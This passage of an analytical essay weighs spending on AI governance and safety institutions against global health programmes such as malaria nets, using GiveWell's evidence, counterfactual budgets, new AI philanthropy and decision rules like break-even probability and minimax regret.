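The health estimates rest partly on experiments. GiveWell bases its estimate of the effect of nets mainly on a review that pools 23 randomised controlled trials. Chance decides who gets a net in these trials, so a difference in illness between those who get one and those who don't is probably due to the nets.

GiveWell has also checked whether the trial results hold in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Net campaigns reach the country's provinces at different times, so GiveWell could use a household survey to compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after it. Children born in the year after a campaign had a death rate about 16% lower, close to the fall of at most about 14% that GiveWell's model implied. But the result for that year could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval reported in GiveWell's *Footnotes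 for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* ran from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3. The evidence was stronger when GiveWell tested all the groups born after a campaign together. GiveWell was a little too confident in announcing that it had "confirmed" the effect on child deaths, but the check still supports the nets, because it could have found no benefit.

Other parts of the estimate are much weaker. Few deaths of Congolese children have a reliable recorded cause, and GiveWell admits that its malaria death rate comes from a model based on little direct data. For similar reasons, the WHO's estimate of 610,000 malaria deaths worldwide has a range of 561,000 to 738,000.

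Nobody has measured how far a governance body lowers the risk from AI, and it is hard to imagine a trial that could. The best anyone can do is multiply guesses, as GiveWell does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is, suppose $1 billion of testing has a 5% chance of exposing the decisive fault in time, the company has a 20% chance of acting on the warning, and the fix has a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe that nothing else would have stopped. Together, these guesses imply that the testing lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, four times the reduction needed to match spending on nets. If each of the last three guesses is a third as high, the reduction is about 0.0004 points, roughly a sixth of what is needed.

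Sensible people could hold either set of guesses. The high end of GiveWell's range for the malaria death rate in Nigeria is also three times the low end, but researchers can narrow that range with another survey. They have no such way to decide between guesses of 5% and 2%.

AI governance could even make things worse. Heavy rules in one country might push development toward less careful companies elsewhere, and a badly timed pause could do more harm than good. Bed nets have drawbacks too, but nobody seriously thinks they increase malaria deaths.

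### The case for measured benefits

A reply to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), says that health charities save lives with near-certainty, whereas spending on AI safety reduces a risk of unknown size. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) "Near-certainty" overstates the case for the charities, given GiveWell's ranges. The reply also notes that saving a life through these charities costs about 2,000 times less than the $10 million American regulators will pay. But that gap only shows how much more rich countries spend on their own citizens, not that AI governance saves fewer lives per dollar.

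A better argument for favouring measured benefits is that speculative estimates can top a ranking through error alone. Suppose a funder ranks 20 programmes that are equally good. Trials have measured the effects of ten to within a factor of two, while the estimates for the other ten are guesses that could be wrong by a factor of 100. One of the guesses will almost certainly rank first, because only the guesses can be far too high. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. A funder who knows about it will mark down the most speculative estimates, especially the highest ones.

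Measurement also lets people find their mistakes. GiveWell had a number it could check, so it discovered that it had been overlooking other sources of nets and medicine. If an AI institute's founders overestimated its effect on extinction risk by a factor of 1,000, they could go the next decade without seeing any evidence of the error.

Supporters of work on existential risk sometimes answer that precise estimates hardly matter, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. With trillions of possible lives at stake, they argue, even a tiny cut in the risk is better than any number of bed nets. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has criticised this calculation in detail.

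His *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) begins with a simple model in which every century carries the same chance of extinction, *r*, and every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth only *f* × *v*, however large the risk is. With a 20% risk per century, humanity can expect four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises that to 4.1. The gain is only a tenth of a century because the people saved by the cut still face a 20% risk in every later century.

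The benefit becomes astronomical only if the danger falls sharply within a few centuries and then stays low. People who believe in this "time of perils" think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period that will end, perhaps because new technology will soon make it safe. Thorstad finds the arguments for this view weak. In his model, stressing how dangerous the world is can weaken the case for funding, because a permanently dangerous world has a short future and so less to save.

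In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad identifies errors that inflate such estimates. One is to assume that a programme lowers the risk permanently, when it would do so only for a few decades. Another is to ignore the other dangers that might end humanity even if this one doesn't. A third is to assume that the population will grow to fill all the space available, though birth rates are falling in much of the world.

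These criticisms hardly affect the comparison with nets, because it counts only people alive today, almost all of whom will be dead within a century whatever happens to later generations. Thorstad's model does limit how much a donor can gain by counting future people too. With a 20% risk per century and a steady population, including them makes a given cut in the risk worth roughly ten times as much, rather than millions of times as much. That is a large increase, but not enough to justify a programme whose effect might be a thousand times smaller than its supporters guess.

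### Why leaving out the unmeasured is also a bias

A funder who counts only measured benefits is in effect estimating every other benefit at zero, which is rarely the best guess. That standard would also rule out much of what governments do. For example, no randomised trial has shown how much an embassy or a crisis hotline lowers the chance of war.

GiveWell doesn't follow that rule either. In the Nigerian estimate, 30% of the modelled benefits come from the higher incomes that protected children may earn as adults, and GiveWell then adds 53% for further effects. Much of this is judgement, as is GiveWell's choice to value a child's life at 116 doublings of a poor person's income. GiveWell makes these judgements openly and gives a range for many of them, and funders of AI governance could do the same.

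Some donors fund both approaches. Coefficient Giving supports the programmes that GiveWell recommends alongside what it calls hits-based grants for policy and research, most of which may fail while a few do a great deal of good. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, sees some additional value in supporting safer, better-tested grants, as a way of dividing money between different outlooks, but his colleague Otis Reid thinks that the estimates of cost-effectiveness already take this into account.

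Funders can reasonably discount speculative benefits, but not to zero. If a careful guess puts an AI institution's effect only slightly above the break-even cut in risk, a funder should give the money to health, because the guess is probably too high. If the guess is 100 times the break-even cut, the institution comes out ahead even after a heavy discount. The required cut is so small that some institutions may well exceed it by that much, but nobody knows whether any particular one does. Records of the faults an institute found and companies then fixed would at least replace two of the guesses behind such an estimate with counts.

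### Why the next life costs more

All the comparisons so far use an average cost per life. A donor deciding where to send the next dollar needs the marginal cost, which is usually higher because a good charity spends its first money where it does the most good.

GiveWell gives the example of an imaginary campaign to distribute bed nets. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 per life. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 per life. The average is about $6,700, but anyone who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life saved.

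GiveWell's standards show the same effect. It funds only programmes that do several times as much good per dollar as a benchmark based on giving cash to very poor people. The minimum had fallen from eight times the benchmark to six by May 2026, partly because GiveWell expected more money. Coefficient Giving, which has promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028, has also relaxed its standard. It will now pay up to $100 for an extra year of healthy life, twice its previous limit.

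The Nigerian nets scored 15 times the benchmark, at $4,300 per life saved. A programme with the same mix of benefits that only just reached six times the benchmark would cost about $10,750 per life saved. At that price, the next $1 billion would save about 93,000 people instead of 200,000. To match that, AI governance would have to lower the chance of extinction by only 0.0011 percentage points, or by 0.011 percentage points if there is a 10% chance that the danger is real.

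But the next billion needn't all go to programmes at the minimum. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, suggests treating each large grant as setting a price. The Congolese nets scored about 16 times the benchmark, and even if the charity's next project managed only 12, it would still be twice as good as GiveWell requires. Lewars advises wealthy donors for a living and has an interest in their looking beyond GiveWell, but he still recommends the charity. Against Malaria Foundation (2026), in *Closing the malaria gap*, says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years. Cuts in foreign aid have also left some very good programmes without a funder, which gives donors more good options.

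Returns to AI governance must also fall as its funding grows. A country will probably learn more from its first incident-reporting system than from a fifth group of evaluators testing the same model. Returns to health programmes may fall more slowly, because it is easier to deliver bed nets to another province than to repeat a successful piece of policy work. A donor with $1 million may therefore choose differently between governance and health from one with $1 billion, even if they agree about the danger.

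## Would the money have gone to those causes?

Britain spends $80 million a year on its AI Security Institute, and it wouldn't otherwise have spent that money on mosquito nets. The counterfactual use of money is what the funder would have done with it instead. That use is often worth much less than the best use, and it differs between governments, companies and donors.

Whether to count the best alternative use of the money or the use it would actually have had depends on the question. A donor choosing where to give should compare AI governance with the best alternative, because she is free to choose it, even if she would otherwise have spent the money on herself. But someone who says that funding today's AI institutions leads to more deaths is claiming that fewer people would die without them, which depends on where the money would otherwise have gone.

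### Governments

In Britain the Treasury sets each ministry's spending limit several years ahead, and the ministry divides the money among its programmes. The AI Security Institute's £60 million a year comes out of the science ministry's research budget. If ministers closed the institute, the money would most likely go to something else in that budget, such as computing power for AI researchers, or back to the Treasury.

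Foreign aid has its own budget, which the government sets as a share of national income. In February 2025 the prime minister announced that aid would fall from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, to pay for defence. That cut is roughly £6 billion a year, about a hundred times the institute's budget. The science ministry pays for some research that counts as aid, but while the share is fixed, more aid from one ministry tends to mean less from another.

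The American system separates the causes even more firmly. Each year the appropriations committees in Congress divide the money they control among twelve bills, each written by a different subcommittee. A subcommittee that cuts a programme can normally spend the savings only within its own bill.

| What the money pays for | Bill it comes from |
|---|---|
| The AI centre at NIST | Commerce, Justice, Science |
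| NASA's search for dangerous asteroids | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| Vaccines and drugs for health emergencies | Labor, Health and Human Services, Education |
| Securing nuclear material abroad | Energy and Water |
| Most aid for malaria and other global health | State Department and foreign operations |

Asteroid detection is the only one of these causes that comes close to competing directly with the AI centre for money. Congress set aside the centre's $10 million within a larger sum for NIST's AI work, so without the centre, NIST would probably have spent that money on other AI research.

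The administration cut US foreign aid in 2025 because it wanted to spend less on aid, not because it was short of $10 million. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion from July 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, puts the cuts at roughly $40 billion a year, about 4,000 times the centre's $10 million budget.

Almost none of what governments spend on AI governance would therefore have become foreign aid. Taxpayers still give something up, but it is more likely to be a faster supercomputer than aid that would have saved a child's life. A finance minister should still ask what the best use of the money would be, and has less excuse than a science minister for not asking, because finance ministers can move money between ministries.

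### Companies

Without AI safety laws, a company would keep most of the money it now spends on compliance. It might hire more engineers, rent more chips or report a higher profit. This could help people with malaria only through the share of profit that charities now have a claim on.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away shares worth about 7.5% of Anthropic, and the company plans to put another 5% into a fund for public benefit. If compliance costs each company $30 million a year, the top of the range estimated for a large developer, and shareholders bear the whole cost, about $8 million a year would fall on the foundation and a little under $4 million on the shares promised at Anthropic. Only part of this money would have gone to global health.

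### Coefficient Giving

Donors are the funders of AI governance most likely to have funded health or pandemic work instead. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, already funds both. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

An early account by Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, describes dividing money among "worldviews", one focused on the welfare of people alive today, another on animals, and another on global catastrophic risks. Berger writes in Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that, within that division, the aim is to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them. This means that if an extra dollar would do more good in one fund than in another, money should move to the first until the difference disappears.

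If Coefficient applied that rule perfectly, its last dollar for AI would do as much good, by its own estimate, as its last dollar for health. A false alarm would mean that the estimate for AI had been far too high and that health should have received more money. Berger concedes that some choices between funds are still zero-sum, but says nearly every fund has a bigger budget in 2026.

| Coefficient's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
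|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | About $100 million | About $100 million | $1 billion |

The first two rows come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The $351 million is less than the "over $400 million" that Coefficient reported to 80,000 Hours for 2025, perhaps because the higher figure included biosecurity. The early figures in the last row are averages from a three-year pledge of $300 million.

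Coefficient quickly increased its commitment to GiveWell. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for 2026, and in July it raised that to $1 billion. At the end of November it added $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028, bringing the three-year total to $4.5 billion. Much of the malaria money will go through a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, and will concentrate on the countries with the most cases.

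Spending has not kept up with the promises. By November 30, Coefficient had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants for 2026, worth about $373 million, Reid writes. GiveWell, which also has other donors, committed $418 million in all of 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

Some people in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, complained that the $1 billion gift was a mistake. *Eric Dalva's quick takes* argued that money for AI, biosecurity and several other causes would do much more good over ten years than money for global health. Others replied that the gift might not take much from those causes, since Moskovitz had said he was "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories". Dalva found that reassuring.

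When AI and health budgets rise together, that is evidence against the simplest version of the opportunity-cost complaint, in which each new AI grant cancels a shipment of bed nets. There may still be a trade-off, because each budget might have grown more without the other. Good Ventures could also have saved the AI money for health grants in 2030.

Part of what Coefficient spends on AI safety could eventually buy malaria nets. Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and it will now give any shares it receives to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). It wants to keep its AI policy work independent by ensuring that neither it nor Good Ventures has a financial interest in the companies. The charity expects no cash from the gift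 for some time.

Even a direct transfer from AI to health would increase health funding by less than the amount transferred. After the July announcement, commenters on the forum post *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* discussed whether GiveWell's other donors should now give elsewhere. One suggested that Coefficient's money covered most of what GiveWell would spend in 2026, so everyone else was free to give elsewhere. Another objected that GiveWell would make more grants if it had more money. If the first commenter is even partly right, an extra $100 million from an AI donor would push some existing health donors toward other causes.

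Donors who fund little besides AI safety would probably have chosen other work on AI. Suppose, as a guess, that a quarter of all donors' governance money would otherwise have gone to programmes like GiveWell's, and that the rest would have gone to technical AI research, biosecurity or animal welfare, or stayed unspent. On the earlier estimate of donors' governance spending, that quarter is about $50 million to $230 million a year, enough to save roughly 10,000 to 46,000 lives. That is still a large number, though much lower than the 74,000 to 280,000 lives that the best use of every payer's money could save.

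### The new AI fortunes

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 may change these sums, because the shares pledged to charity now have a market price. The co-founders say they will give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

Separately, Anthropic proposes in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) to commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The shares would be worth about $75 billion at the offering's $1.5 trillion valuation. For every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline, the board could add another 2%.

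Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, values it at about $220 billion. The first estimate implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion and the second nearly $850 billion, so most of the disagreement is about the company's value.

Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, wrote the essay behind most predictions of a charitable boom. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Ransohoff expects about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away 10% of that each year, the total would be $37 billion a year, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* gives her range as $37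 billion to $100 billion a year.

Very little of this can be spent today.

| Source | Estimated size | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion at the offering price | They have to keep the promise, and sell or donate the shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion at the offering's valuation | Stockholders have to approve it, and somebody has to choose the recipients |
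| Anthropic's employees | No reliable total | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion to $220 billion | It has to turn shares in one company into cash, though it has promised to give $1 billion in 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | About $2 billion in 2026 | Its staff have to find and check the grants |

The assumption that donors will spend 10% a year may be the weakest part of the forecast. Reob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger at the Asterisk event, said that rich people in earlier waves of philanthropy gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, $370 billion would produce about $5.5 billion a year. Reich worries most about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them postpone the gift indefinitely. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average,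 though Reich pointed out that some accounts pay nothing for decades.

Reich also gave a reason to expect faster giving. People who believe AI will soon make the world rich should want to spend now, while money is still scarce. Berger called 10% "not a crazy assumption" but thought the range of possible outcomes was very wide.

Even $5.5 billion a year would be at least six times what donors now spend on AI governance. If the new donors wanted to fund either an AI auditor or a malaria programme, a shortage of money would be a poor reason to choose between them.

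The new donors may not want to fund those causes. Anthropic says its fund could address AI's effect on workers, and mentions direct payments to particular groups of people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided by late October. The US treasury secretary said at least one co-founder will soon give to Trump Accounts, an American savings scheme for children. But International Health Policies' *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has called global health a growing focus for the company. Berger expects the new donors to defer to established groups such as his own well under half the time.

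### People may be scarcer than money

AI governance already has trouble spending what donors offer it. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient's AI governance team for another funder, calls this a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. If these grantmakers direct $1 billion in 2026, each will be responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

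Hazell regularly saw proposals stall or fail because nobody had time to assess them, although they seemed good enough to fund. Coefficient closed its open call for AI governance proposals, partly so that its staff could concentrate on finding founders for new organisations. Money that the AI team can't place usually stays unspent rather than going to other causes, such as mosquito nets.

A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, found the title's claim hard to believe. He has sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he could name five organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo, that could each use an extra $10 million. He asked why Coefficient couldn't find such groups if temporary grantmakers can do it in a month or two. Coefficient replied that some groups want money from other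 funders so as not to depend on one, others could spend more usefully but not usefully enough to meet its standard, and some were waiting for staff to review them. Part of the apparent staff shortage is therefore due to a high standard or a wish for more varied funding.

The staff shortage has also proved easier to work around than Coefficient expected. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but in August alone Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety. It now needs fewer people to approve each grant and makes larger grants, such as $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million toward an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Large, quick grants move more money per grantmaker, but they suit established groups better than new ones and leave less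 time to notice a bad idea. Coefficient still describes staff time as the main limit on its impact.

Salaries are only part of what skilled staff cost, because an expert who joins an AI governance body leaves some other job undone. If those experts would otherwise have been fighting epidemics, the loss could be serious even with plenty of money around. The evidence on where they would have worked is mostly anecdotal, but it points toward other jobs in AI or technology:

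- Berger says that some people Coefficient tries to hire see safety work at the big AI companies as about equally useful, and could earn millions of dollars a year there.
- Hazell took the grantmaking job after graduate school because he wanted to work in AI safety and had no other offer in the field.
- MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that over 80% of its former participants now work in AI safety and security. One of its own recent recruits had spent ten years as a data scientist at Uber.
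- Government AI institutes have struggled to keep their staff, Berger told Smith, and he thinks experts whom donors pay today could later join regulators.

Hiring for AI governance therefore seems to take people mainly from AI companies and technical safety research. A company that loses a safety specialist may become less careful, which is harmful if the danger is real. If the danger is a false alarm, the world mostly loses some commercial software.

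Biosecurity is the clearest exception, because the same few experts can advise on dangerous viruses and on what AI models reveal about them. Generalists are another exception. The recruiting post's defenders say that Coefficient often hires grantmakers straight from university, and a capable graduate could learn to assess vaccine programmes instead. AI organisations can also recruit health specialists, as the OpenAI Foundation did when it hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on using AI against disease.

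Health programmes can get results with fewer specialists per dollar, since much of their spending goes on nets, medicine and local workers. Coefficient gives this as one reason for sending so much through GiveWell. The Center for Global Development's researchers argue that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively. If the new fortunes reach charities, health is likely to absorb much more of the money than AI governance can, whatever the donors think about the danger.

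### If AI stalls

All these forecasts depend on the price of a few companies' shares. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes future health funding as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the fraction that goes to charity soon, and the fraction of those donations that goes to health and related causes. If each number turned out to be half of what a charity expected, the charity would get an eighth of the money it expected.

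Coefficient Giving's health team funds only projects above a minimum level of cost-effectiveness. It raised that minimum in 2023, partly because Coefficient's assets had fallen, according to *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). A health project then had to provide a year of healthy life for a little under $50. Good Ventures' assets later rose by about half, and by July 2026 the limit was $100. A project that cost $70 per healthy year would therefore have qualified in 2026 but not in 2023.

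The cost of a false alarm depends partly on why the alarm was false. If AI stalls, AI companies will probably lose much of their value and charities will have less to spend, so a dollar that a donor saved in 2026 instead of spending on AI governance would be especially useful. If the limit returns to $50 per healthy year, $1 million would buy at least 20,000 such years at the margin, twice as many as at $100.

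If AI becomes powerful and turns out to be safe, the fortunes will probably grow instead, and Coefficient Giving expects a much richer world to need less health aid. Money wasted on AI governance in 2026 would then be easier to replace, although the replacement would come too late for a child who dies of malaria in 2027. Each wasted dollar therefore does more damage in the weak-AI world, which is the less likely of the two.

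A stall in AI would also partly correct the waste, because donors whose wealth comes from AI would have less to give to AI governance. But they would have less to give to health charities too. Coefficient Giving admits that the money it is counting on may never appear, and a charity can't easily shrink after it has hired staff and promised bed nets to another province. Forecasts of giving have been wrong before. In 2023 GiveWell expected to raise $421 million in 2024 from donors other than Coefficient, but it raised $307 million.

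The same dependence creates a conflict of interest. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because the more the companies are worth, the more money there is to investigate them. A funder who holds AI shares might hesitate to support a rule that would lower their price. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. That removes the personal motive, but the charitable budget still depends on the shares.

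Public institutes have steadier funding. Britain has planned its institute's budget until 2030, whatever happens to AI share prices. If AI stalled in 2028, the institute would still have most of its budget even though it would have less to do.

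## How should the possible waste be weighed against the possible catastrophe?

Even a funder who knows exactly where the money would otherwise go has to choose before anyone knows whether the danger is real. The choice is therefore a bet, and simple algebra gives the odds at which it is fair.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a government has $100 million and can either build an AI institution or leave the money to its other use. The choice depends on four numbers, the last three in millions of dollars:

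- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *L* is the loss the institution averts if the danger is real.
- *R* is the institution's residual value if the danger is a false alarm.
- *B* is the value of the counterfactual use of the money.

*L* is much smaller than the cost of the catastrophe, because no institution is certain to prevent one. If a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion and the institution would make it 0.1 percentage points less likely, *L* is $2 billion, or 2,000 in units of $1 million.

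On average, building is worth *pL* + (1 − *p*)*R*, and not building is worth *B*. The break-even probability is the value of *p* that makes the two equal:

*pL* + (1 − *p*)*R* = *B*

*p* = (*B* − *R*) ÷ (*L* − *R*)

If the chance of real danger is above this threshold, the government should build the institution. The formula holds when *R* < *B* < *L*. If *R* is at least as large as *B*, the institution is a no-regret measure, and building it is worthwhile at any *p*. The table holds *L* at 2,000 and varies *R* and *B*.

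| Other use (*B*) | Residual value (*R*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5% |
| 100 | 40 | 3% |
| 100 | 100 or more | None: build at any *p* |
| 1,000 | 40 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 37.5% |

The other use of the money does one dollar's worth of good per dollar in the first three rows and ten dollars' worth in the last two. This change raises the break-even probability from 3% to 49%, and multiplying the residual value by ten only lowers it to 37.5%. Two people who agree that there is a 10% chance of real danger, and agree about everything the institution would do, can still disagree about funding it because they have different alternatives in mind.

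The break-even probability also depends on *L*. If the institution averts only half as much, the 3% in the second row becomes 6%, and with the better alternative, funding the institution would break even only if the danger were certain.

The formula treats *B* as the same in both worlds. This slightly understates the case for funding the institution, because a child saved from malaria by a bed net may die in the catastrophe a few years later.

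### Choosing without a probability

Many people don't trust any estimate of *p*. Minimax regret is a decision rule that doesn't need one. Regret is the gap between what a choice achieved and what the best choice would have achieved in the world that turned out to be real. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Danger is real | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | *B* − *R* |
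| Don't build | *L* − *B* | 0 |

A government following the rule builds if *B* − *R* is less than *L* − *B*, or equivalently if *B* is less than the average of *L* and *R*. That average is also the expected value of building when *p* is one half. With two outcomes, minimax regret is therefore the same as assuming a 50% chance that the danger is real.

With *B* at 1,000 and *R* at 40, the largest regret is 960 for building and 1,000 for not building, so the government builds, by a narrow margin. If it used expected value instead and put the probability of danger at 10%, it would compare 236 with 1,000 and not build. Minimax regret avoids an argument about probabilities, but its drawback is serious, because the government would build even if the danger had one chance in a million, and only disproof of the danger could change its decision.

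Minimising the maximum regret matches giving each world a 50% probability only when there are two possible worlds. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models of the climate and the economy, found the best emissions policy for each, and then tried every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonisation in 2050. A policy that gave all 100 models equal weight did so nearly 30 years later.

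The reason is that mistakes in one direction cost more. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and in the worst cases fifteen times as much. (Some of the 30-year gap may come from how the study measured regret, since a policy that minimised average regret also finished in 2050. In matching units, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare.)

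Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so people must argue instead about which possible worlds to include. Adding one more terrible world can change the decision, however unlikely that world is.

Sometimes the exact probability matters little. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory dividing its computing power among customers, new abilities and safety. Moving some of it from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a very dangerous scenario and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. In both scenarios, this comes close to the best rule tested. Gan also uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division before anyone knows how well safety research works, and finds that committing early loses little unless safety work also speeds up AI's abilities. If the danger proved a false alarm, however, customers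 would have given up services without any benefit.

### When to wait for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

The two-outcome model can put a price on the delay. Suppose that in a year everyone will know whether the danger is real. A government that waits avoids wasting money on a false alarm, which saves it *B* − *R*. If the danger is real, however, the institution starts late and averts a smaller loss, *L*′. Waiting is better than building now if

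*p*(*L* − *L*′) < (1 − *p*)(*B* − *R*)

With *p* at 10%, *B* at 100 and *R* at 40, the right-hand side is 54, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 540 of the 2,000 in protection. With *p* at 50%, that limit falls to 60, so delay is harder to justify when the danger is more likely.

The evidence also has to be strong enough to change the decision. If another quiet year would lower the probability from 10% to 5%, but the break-even probability is 3%, the government will still build, and waiting will not have improved its decision.

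A small pilot is a middle course between building and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms should adopt AI, starts from the standard result that a firm should usually want more than a positive expected return before committing to a cost it can't recover, because waiting keeps its choice open. But a firm that only waits learns nothing about using the technology. By running a pilot, it can learn this at some cost and leave the big decision for later.

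The same idea applies to an AI institution. The figures in the table are invented, but the pilot's cost of $10 million is about what Congress gives the American AI centre. Everyone eventually learns whether the danger is real, with either the pilot or the wait, but the pilot leaves a trained staff that can expand quickly.

| Choice | Danger is real | False alarm | Expected value if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
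| Build now | 2,000 | 40 | 236 |
| Run a pilot, then decide | 1,800 | 90 | 261 |
| Wait, then decide | 1,000 | 100 | 190 |
| Never build | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With these numbers, the pilot is the best choice when the danger is between about 1% and 20% likely. Below that range the government should wait, and above it the government should build in full. The pilot loses much of its appeal if officials will renew it every year out of habit, because it then becomes a small institution instead of leading to a decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a sequence of decisions is a true option only if the downside is limited and a meaningful choice remains.

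Climate economists have studied when to act early and when to wait and learn more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. It adds that in realistic climate models, irreversible damage usually matters more than the value of waiting.

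AI looks closer to the second case. Its abilities can change a lot in a year, and researchers still can't run realistic tests for the most dangerous properties. The clearest proof that people can permanently lose control of AI would come only after they had lost it.

A funder who waits doesn't stop the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which means scaling a technology up to see what happens, from learning by waiting, which means holding it steady while new information arrives over time. Learning by doing risks irreversible harm, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. If a donor postpones a grant while companies keep building larger models, society is still learning by doing.

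They prove that the safest policy in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology can grow in each period and which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The proof assumes that the regulator can see the technology's scale and enforce the cap, which no government can yet do for AI. A government that wanted such a limit would have to build some of the institutions before it had the evidence.

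The best argument for waiting is that early work goes out of date. Testers who learn to examine 2026 models may know little that helps them examine 2030 models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that postponing safety research can be worthwhile only if stronger models would make the research more productive and early knowledge would have become less useful by the time people needed it. Even then, the lost protection and the danger during the later pause may outweigh the benefits of delay.

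Some people who ask for more evidence don't want it. Casper and colleagues note that defenders of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985 used calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay regulation. A sincere sceptic can avoid suspicion of stalling by funding the research that would settle the matter.

### Three economic estimates

To put *L* in dollars, economists often start from the value of a statistical life, about $10 million in the United States. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death for everyone is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Two of the main estimates build on this idea and reach large sums without counting future generations. Another adds up humanity's well-being over an unlimited future.

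Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical American who cares only about their own life. This person faces a single risk of extinction ten years from now and chooses what share of income to spend each year on lowering it. In the baseline, the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter. The table shows the best share of GDP to spend each year.

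| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes a fifth of what is removable | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

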